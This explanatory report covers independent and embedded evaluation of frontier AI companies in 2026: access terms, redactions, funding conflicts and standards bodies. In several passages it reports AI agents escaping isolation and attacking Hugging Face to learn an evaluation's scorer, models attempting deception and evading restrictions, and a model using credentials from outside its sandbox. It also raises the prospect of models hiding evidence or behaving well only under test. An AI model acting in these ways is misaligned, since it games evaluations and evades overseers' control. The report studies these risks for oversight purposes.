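METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. So the company under evaluation supplied some of the evidence for the reassuring conclusion. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but METR's own test couldn't have established it.

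### What a test of the finished model misses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

On 26 August, METR published a short investigation of the attack, the same day as reports by OpenAI and Redwood Research. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked and, to a lesser extent, to steal the answers.

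Outside investigators can explain an incident in more detail than a victim could, and they have less reason than the company to play it down. But they start after the damage is done, and they depend on the records that remain. Incomplete records will mislead a second team of investigators in the same way as the first. In an October post, METR warned that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and recommended that developers protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other critical security systems.

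Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an ordinary evaluation before release could not have caught the problem, because the attack happened much earlier in development. When an evaluator receives only the final checkpoint, the company has already been training and using the model for months.

Apollo Research (2026) gives three reasons why testing at the end is not enough. First, some of the worst dangers could arise while a company uses a model internally, for example if the model tampered with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use and what staff do after a warning. An evaluator with access only to the model can't inspect these procedures. Third, a model that can deceive and can recognise a test could behave well for the evaluator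 and differently afterwards.

Apollo hopes to do more embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But OpenAI's experience supports it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. An outsider with a copy of the model and a few weeks would probably have missed these failures too.

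METR reached a related conclusion from its work on Sol. OpenAI had told it about model misbehaviour inside the company, including attempts to deceive and to get around restrictions. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, since worse behaviour would presumably have shown up too. But if a later model misbehaved less, either training could have worked or the model could have become better at avoiding detection. METR says evaluators can't determine which from a conventional pre-release test and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

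### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment.

CNA reported in October that, during negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. To judge the risk, evaluators sometimes needed the information that the companies most wanted to protect. Anthropic became more open as its talks went on, according to a person familiar with them.

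On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started work. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the material to evaluators, who then give the public their evidence and conclusions.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access:

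- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly.
- The third tier adds access much like an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second. So far only METR has it.

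Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It may redact only narrow categories of information, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

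Apollo and Transluce have both published their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out in unusual detail what Transluce may and may not do. UA.News reports some of the limits on Apollo's access in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and on METR's access in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

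| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems, for agreed questions and periods | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; selected alignment tests; transcripts of earlier runs |
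| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Only people OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Works on site; takes disputes first to a contact person at OpenAI |
| Right to publish | Can publish findings without approval | Two reports with its own conclusions | Controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
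| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI therefore has no veto over Apollo's conclusions, but it can remove the evidence that would let a reader judge them. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

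This last right matters because when a company can refuse quietly, readers can't distinguish a question nobody asked from one the company would not answer. If the evaluator can report the refusal, readers may draw their own conclusions, so refusing has a downside for the company. Transluce has a similar right. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and what difference that made.

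The restriction on Transluce's results is harder to defend. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will see results only for released models. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the most serious risks arise before release, so the restriction hides from the public the part of the work that an ordinary evaluation couldn't do. The full report will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions directly to that committee. The evaluators can therefore appeal to someone other than the managers they are assessing, although the committee is also part of the organisation.

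### What deeper access has produced so far

OpenAI's pilots are too new to have produced reports. But METR had already been working inside both companies under other agreements.

A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found new vulnerabilities. This kind of work can improve safety even if outsiders learn few of the details, because the company can fix the vulnerabilities.

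METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is its most ambitious assessment of a single developer. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

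METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The best measurement, which used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, showed scores growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different analysis methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

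Inside access changed this estimate, though not dramatically. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. METR could also judge which internal evidence deserved little weight. In informal polls, employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because employees had given them little thought and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

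METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly in a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version of the risk report could have made the same accusation, but would have found it much harder to support.

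Readers of the main assessment can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of its report and included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

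Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but because both favor redaction, nobody outside can tell whether Anthropic would have published more if safety had been the only concern. McCandlish also said that this assessment began well before the embedded evaluator scheme and was separate from it, so it isn't yet a test of the new terms.

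The redactions matter most for METR's forecast of AI progress. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. Without that analysis, readers lack the evidence they need to judge METR's tentative conclusion for themselves.

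### How independent is an invited guest?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has close social ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

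The essay appeared in September, a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. That change doesn't affect the social ties, however, and Anthropic still decides who evaluates it and whether the arrangement continues, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free use of the models. But any evaluator of frontier models depends on the developers for access. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report, including the offer of a silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions.

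Jacob Krell, a security professional at Suzu Labs, shares the concern about staffing. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he compares METR's six people with the resident teams that examine large banks. He expects the six to use most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents and to produce findings only on the areas they have time to reach. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the scheme as exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for, though he doesn't discuss the team's size.

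METR's acceleration assessment, a substantial study of one question, took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Six people working full-time for four months would provide about 100 person-weeks, which should be enough to study several such questions but not to watch everything a frontier developer does. Krell's objection is therefore stronger against treating the embedded team as a general audit than against using it to investigate problems chosen in advance.

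Altman had promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic, but thezvi argues that OpenAI's November agreements don't give evaluators employee-level access, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. thezvi still calls the four evaluators good choices and is glad the pilots are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to start them.

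OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer embedded engagements to follow. It also says they support its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. Transluce expects a more complete assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but the two sides have not settled the details. These plans address the complaint only if evaluators get the later access.

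### METR's proposal as a yardstick

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own proposal for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. It wants evaluators to answer three questions about a developer. What do the company's internal incidents show about its models' alignment, and could training be hiding evidence of something worse? Could the company's internal agents do serious harm undetected? How much is AI speeding up the company's research? According to CNA, METR also asks developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

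Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to this standard. METR can publish without approval and can discuss the redactions, and the company encourages its employees to talk to METR. Anthropic's first tier falls further short because SecureBio still needs permission to publish.

OpenAI's terms are strong on openness about limits but weak on interviews. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI selects, and it may need the company's confirmation before publishing what they say. An employee might hesitate to raise a serious concern in such an interview. OpenAI's first phase also concentrates on alignment and safeguards, which covers the first two of METR's questions but not the third.

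METR takes part in both of these schemes, so it is not a neutral judge of them. But its conditions are modest, and a company could meet all of them and still keep a great deal secret.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators' access matters less than public evidence. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor can check a company's accounts because accounting has settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Evaluators therefore have to rely largely on judgement, and if the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't dispute that judgement or develop better methods.

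Her argument is strongest for a study like METR's on acceleration, where the experts who saw the evidence were unsure what it meant. It is weaker for simpler questions, such as whether monitoring covers every internal agent, which an evaluator can confirm without publishing how the monitoring works. Apollo Research similarly argues that an outsider could review sensitive material from training runs and report only the conclusion.

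Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need secrecy too. If a developer sees the questions in advance, it can train its model to pass, and the test no longer measures much. When a company provides the computers an evaluator works on, the setup therefore has to prevent the company from seeing the tests and the evaluator from copying the model.

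### A small market for evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, describes third-party assessment of frontier models as "relatively nascent", and the same few evaluators keep appearing. METR, for example, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its Frontier Risk Report also covered Google and Meta.

Apollo argues that detecting scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers don't share) takes different skills from building a model. One outside organisation can gather people with those skills and spread their work across several developers. It can also recognise a problem at one company that it has already seen at another. Apollo adds that this works only if outside reviews become normal, not if a single cooperative developer permits them.

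But a shared evaluator also holds several companies' secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by code names. METR still had two notable security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information was reached. Evaluators become more attractive targets as they gain deeper access.

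A shared evaluator's mistakes can also affect several companies at once. In 2026, models from several companies reached real systems during tests run by one contractor, Irregular. Suppose three developers each hire a different contractor, and each contractor has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to isolate its tests properly. There is a 27 per cent chance that at least one developer is affected and a 0.1 per cent chance that all three are. If all three hire the same contractor, and it uses the same setup for each, both chances are 10 per cent, so a failure is less likely but would affect all three.

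If three evaluators use different methods, one of them may notice a danger the others overlook. If every developer relies on the same evaluator, all their models face the same tests, and no other evaluator will catch a model that passes when it should have failed. OpenAI's choice of four evaluators with different specialities reduces this risk somewhat, but they will mostly examine different questions, so a second team will still rarely check what the first one found.

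## Who pays the evaluators, and does the money bias them?

Most third-party evaluators of frontier models are small organisations, and only a handful of companies can hire them or give them access to their models. An evaluator that falls out with one developer may lose much of its income, its access to important models, or both. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

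### Why the number of clients matters

Suppose an evaluator has several clients that each pay it the same fee, and it finds something embarrassing about one of them. If it publishes the finding, that client has a 50 per cent chance of leaving, so publishing costs the evaluator half a fee on average. If it keeps quiet, the public has a 5 per cent chance of finding out, and then every client leaves because the evaluator's reports are worthless.

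An evaluator with 20 clients loses one fee on average by keeping quiet about a problem (5 per cent of 20), so honesty is cheaper. With five clients, it loses a quarter of a fee on average and does better by hiding the problem. The break-even point is ten clients, which is more than the number of frontier developers on most counts.

The example assumes that the other clients don't mind a strict evaluator. If they do, the evaluator loses more money by being honest. Five companies that watch one another closely are likely to notice how an evaluator treated a rival.

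Developers could make the problem worse while trying to protect their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks in October 2026 about barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. In the example, an evaluator with a single client would lose almost nothing by keeping quiet. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is less restrictive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the embedded team keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR can therefore work at OpenAI too.

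### A paid evaluator with other business

Accenture, a consulting company, is the clearest case of an evaluator that depends on fees. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to pay for the work directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Because that figure is each company's own investment, it doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

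Anthropic said it was paying the evaluator because the work was urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that it is awkward to announce one arrangement while stating a preference for another. But no pooled fund existed, so a company that waited for one would have had no paid evaluator.

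Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which sells services built around Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model. Accenture says the two companies have also launched a joint cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture is large enough to survive without the evaluation fees, so the partnership is probably a more serious conflict of interest than the fees.

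Business Insider's *Accenture struck a deal with Anthropic* reported that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI eight days before the one with Anthropic. Accenture therefore has less reason to favour one company over the other, but it still benefits if customers trust frontier AI in general.

On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation work, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on embedded evaluators. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, had organised the letter. It sets three minimum conditions for an evaluator:

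- No frontier AI company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with those companies.
- It takes no payment or other reward that depends on what it finds.

The letter's third condition would allow a fixed fee from the company under evaluation, so Accenture's fee may be acceptable. But Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also mentions this conflict. The forum's members have an interest here too, because a ban on other business would exclude large consulting firms that compete with them.

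Smaller evaluators also sell services to developers. Epoch AI's *Support us* discloses paid model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot of a new benchmark for Anthropic in 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on professional tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, presented at a 2025 machine learning conference, notes that keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training on them but also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a private evaluator's business relationships have affected its results.

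### An evaluator that refuses fees

METR relies mainly on donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because donors may pay their commitments over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the six-month figure to get an annual rate of $142 million, which may overstate METR's yearly income for the same reason.

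METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

METR's rule on donations from employees used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from employees of the companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. That rule could have let people with a personal stake in the companies supply nearly half of METR's money.

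A company can still influence an evaluator that refuses fees. METR wasn't paid for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### Donors who own part of a developer

A company's shareholders can also fund its evaluators. The best-known allegation concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed in a widely read post that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund METR through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos reported the claim but did not check it.

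Parts of the story are better supported. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. It later put the donated stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company. Moskovitz confirmed that their foundation holds all their Anthropic shares and said they do not benefit personally. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

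The link from those shares to METR is weaker. METR's list of named supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, although it ends with "many others". It does include people and funds linked to Anthropic's early investors, such as Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn largely finances. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as another participant. These connections don't show what stake either man has in Anthropic today or how much of METR's budget came from each source.

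The incentive could be large. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 0.8 per cent stake would be worth about $7.7 billion. A 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would reduce the value of that stake by about $77 million, more than all the commitments METR announced in August. Even if a charity owns the shares, its grants depend on their value.

But a donor's incentive to influence a report isn't evidence that the donor did so. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk assessments, which it would be unlikely to do if it were under orders to protect the share price. Donors could still influence the work indirectly, by affecting which organisations grow and which dangers those organisations study.

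It is unclear which way such donors would push evaluators. A shareholder might want reassuring reports, while a philanthropist who worries about AI catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Bass suggests that alarm raises Anthropic's value, in which case both motives would favor alarming reports. The available evidence doesn't show which of these possibilities is right.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces many such connections among investors, charities, AI companies and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded charities that then set up the industry's environmental inspectors. He doesn't try to measure the effect of these relationships on any finding. His main argument is that an evaluator also needs the public's trust. He applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest: if METR published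 the details, "would a reasonable person not affiliated with METR have materially less trust" in the assessment? A reader who knew of the connections above might reasonably answer yes.

### Free access and future jobs

Evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which donors' money can't buy. METR uses large numbers of free tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering, though with enough money it could pay for its use of public models. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, and several companies provided it even when METR wasn't evaluating their models.

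Employment creates a more personal dependence. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is partly unavoidable, because developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete for staff with developers whose pay offers are rising rapidly.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) identifies two conflicts of interest. An evaluator who used to work at the company they are assessing may still hold shares they can't yet sell, and an evaluator may hope to get a job there. The first is fairly easy to deal with, and Anthropic already considers equity in the company incompatible with independence. The second is harder because nobody has to disclose their interest in a job they haven't applied for. Requiring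 evaluators to wait before joining a company they had assessed would help, but would also make evaluation a less attractive career.

### From Enron to Gujarat

The usual warning about auditors' incentives is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud in the early 2000s rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. This is a close precedent for an evaluator that has other business with the company it evaluates. But one case can't show how much the consulting fees mattered, since Andersen would also have lost its audit fees if Enron had dismissed it.

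An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence about cause and effect. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state's environmental regulator required certain industrial plants to submit pollution audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Over two years, the researchers studied 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under different rules:

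1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (fine particles in the air), when about 59 per cent actually did. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

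Besides changing what the regulator knew about the plants, better auditing led them to pollute less. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the results can't isolate the effect of central payment. If repeat measurements produced most of the effect, a pooled fund without them might achieve less than hoped.

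### What carries over to AI

The experiment supports the concern about companies choosing and paying their own evaluators. Auditors in Gujarat who reported the truth could expect to lose work to those who didn't, which suggests that bad incentives can corrupt an entire market even when no firm is unusually dishonest.

The remedy is harder to transfer to AI. Repeat measurements worked because a second inspector could measure the same smokestack. Some AI evaluations can be repeated in a similar way, for example by having a second team rerun a test on the same checkpoint. But some questions, such as whether a model might deceive its developer, still lack a settled method. If two teams disagreed on such a question, their disagreement would not show which of them was biased.

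Random assignment would be harder to apply to frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, where a regulator required audits of hundreds of plants and could punish violations. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and most of their evaluations are voluntary, so a developer assigned a strict evaluator could leave the scheme. Evaluators would also need to be interchangeable, but Apollo specialises in deception and SecureBio in biology.

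The auditors in Gujarat also depended on the plants for income, so the evidence applies more directly to an evaluator like Accenture than to one like METR. For an evaluator like METR, access and social ties are the larger concerns.

### Who should pay instead?

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Developers would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would have to meet minimum standards and rotate between companies after a set period, and they would have a protected way to report interference.

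In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie estimated that a leading company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Spending has risen a lot since then. A charge of 0.05 per cent on the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta forecast for 2026 would raise about $360–370 million, five times METR's new commitments. The actual sum would be smaller because only spending on general-purpose AI would count.

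The proposed charge on capital spending would collect little directly from OpenAI and Anthropic because they rent most of their computing power, even though they are among the companies most in need of evaluation. A charge on what developers spend on computing, whether they own or rent it, would be fairer.

Pooled funding would also still be somewhat concentrated. On the 2026 forecasts, Amazon alone would supply about 30 per cent of the four companies' payments. If contributions were voluntary, the fund might hesitate to hire someone Amazon disliked. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The pooled fund's independence would therefore depend heavily on who governed it.

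The main remedies compare as follows.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Developers, in proportion to spending | The fund | The fund's contract with its members, or a government if the levy is compulsory |
| Random assignment | A central pool, as in Gujarat | A lottery among qualified evaluators | A regulator, or companies that agree not to leave |
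| Philanthropic funding | Donors | The evaluator and developer, by agreement | The evaluator's own conflict-of-interest policy |
| Ban on other business | Whoever pays now, including the developer | The developer, from a shorter list | The evaluator or developer, unless a law requires it |

Philanthropy is the only one of these that already supports much of the work, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to support a large system. Donors without a conflict of interest also become harder to find as AI companies make up more of the world's wealth. A large foundation with ordinary investments probably owns shares in Google or Microsoft. A rule against any financial interest would exclude too many donors, so it seems more practical to limit the size of the interest and require public disclosure of donors' holdings and gifts.

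A ban on other business would deal with the problem at Accenture and need no new institution. It would also reduce the supply of evaluators, which is already small. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A pooled fund could eventually pay for more evaluators, but neither measure would give them the right to enter a company that refused access.

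## What can standards bodies add when a few companies hold the know-how?

A technical standard is a published set of requirements or methods that many organisations agree to use. A standard for frontier AI could spare evaluators from negotiating separate terms with each developer and would let outsiders judge a company by something other than its own promises. But its writers need to know how frontier models behave, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers.

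### From proposal to certificate

Most standards bodies work in roughly the same way. Somebody proposes a topic, and the members decide whether to take it on. A committee of experts drafts the text and revises it until there is consensus, which means that no important group still strongly objects. The members then vote on the final draft. Companies can adopt the finished standard voluntarily, and for some standards they can hire a certification body to inspect and certify them. The company usually chooses and pays the certification body, so certification can suffer from the same bad incentives as the pollution audits in Gujarat.

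In Europe a standard can also acquire legal effect. CEN and CENELEC bring together the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and the European Commission can ask them for a "harmonised standard", which supplies technical details that a law leaves open. The Commission described the remaining steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Once experts finish a draft, anyone can comment on it in a public enquiry. The national bodies vote, and the Commission checks the text against the law. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a cited standard get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume they comply with the parts of the law it covers.

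### A well-run company or a safe model?

In 2023, two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing a company's work on AI. It requires policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. A certified company has shown an inspector that it has these in place and appears to use them. This has some value, because a company where nobody is responsible for incidents will probably handle them badly.

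The certificate doesn't show that any of the company's models passed a safety test. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox far more often than Mythos 5.2 did. A company could meet a management standard with either model if it had identified the risk, put someone in charge of it and followed its own procedures. A performance standard would specify the test and set a maximum rate for this behavior, which Mythos 5 might well exceed.

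Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy this requirement and ruled the standard unsuitable. One reason, the Commission told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, was that "risk" in the standard means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

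The difference matters because a company that managed only the risk to itself would ignore harm to everyone else. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to consider effects on individuals and society, but this evidently didn't satisfy the Commission.

Performance standards are much harder to write for frontier models than for toys. A standards committee needs a test that predicts behaviour outside the laboratory, and evaluators have few of these so far. It also needs to choose an acceptable failure rate, which is partly a political decision. And once it publishes the test, developers can train their models to pass it. A standard could avoid this problem by specifying how to build a test and keeping the questions secret, but companies would then have to trust whoever wrote the questions.

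Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee on AI standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes more than outcomes, and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, gave the example of bias in training data. A company can follow every step a standard prescribes for detecting and correcting bias, and the harm may still remain.

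### The European committee and its delays

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It replaced this request with an amended one in 2025, after the AI Act became law.

The standards were due by August 2025, but by that April CEN-CENELEC had said they would not be ready until 2026 (Euronews, 2025). The Substack newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed their technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

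*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies adopted in October 2025. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the final vote, and the committee would address any comments in the next version of the standard.

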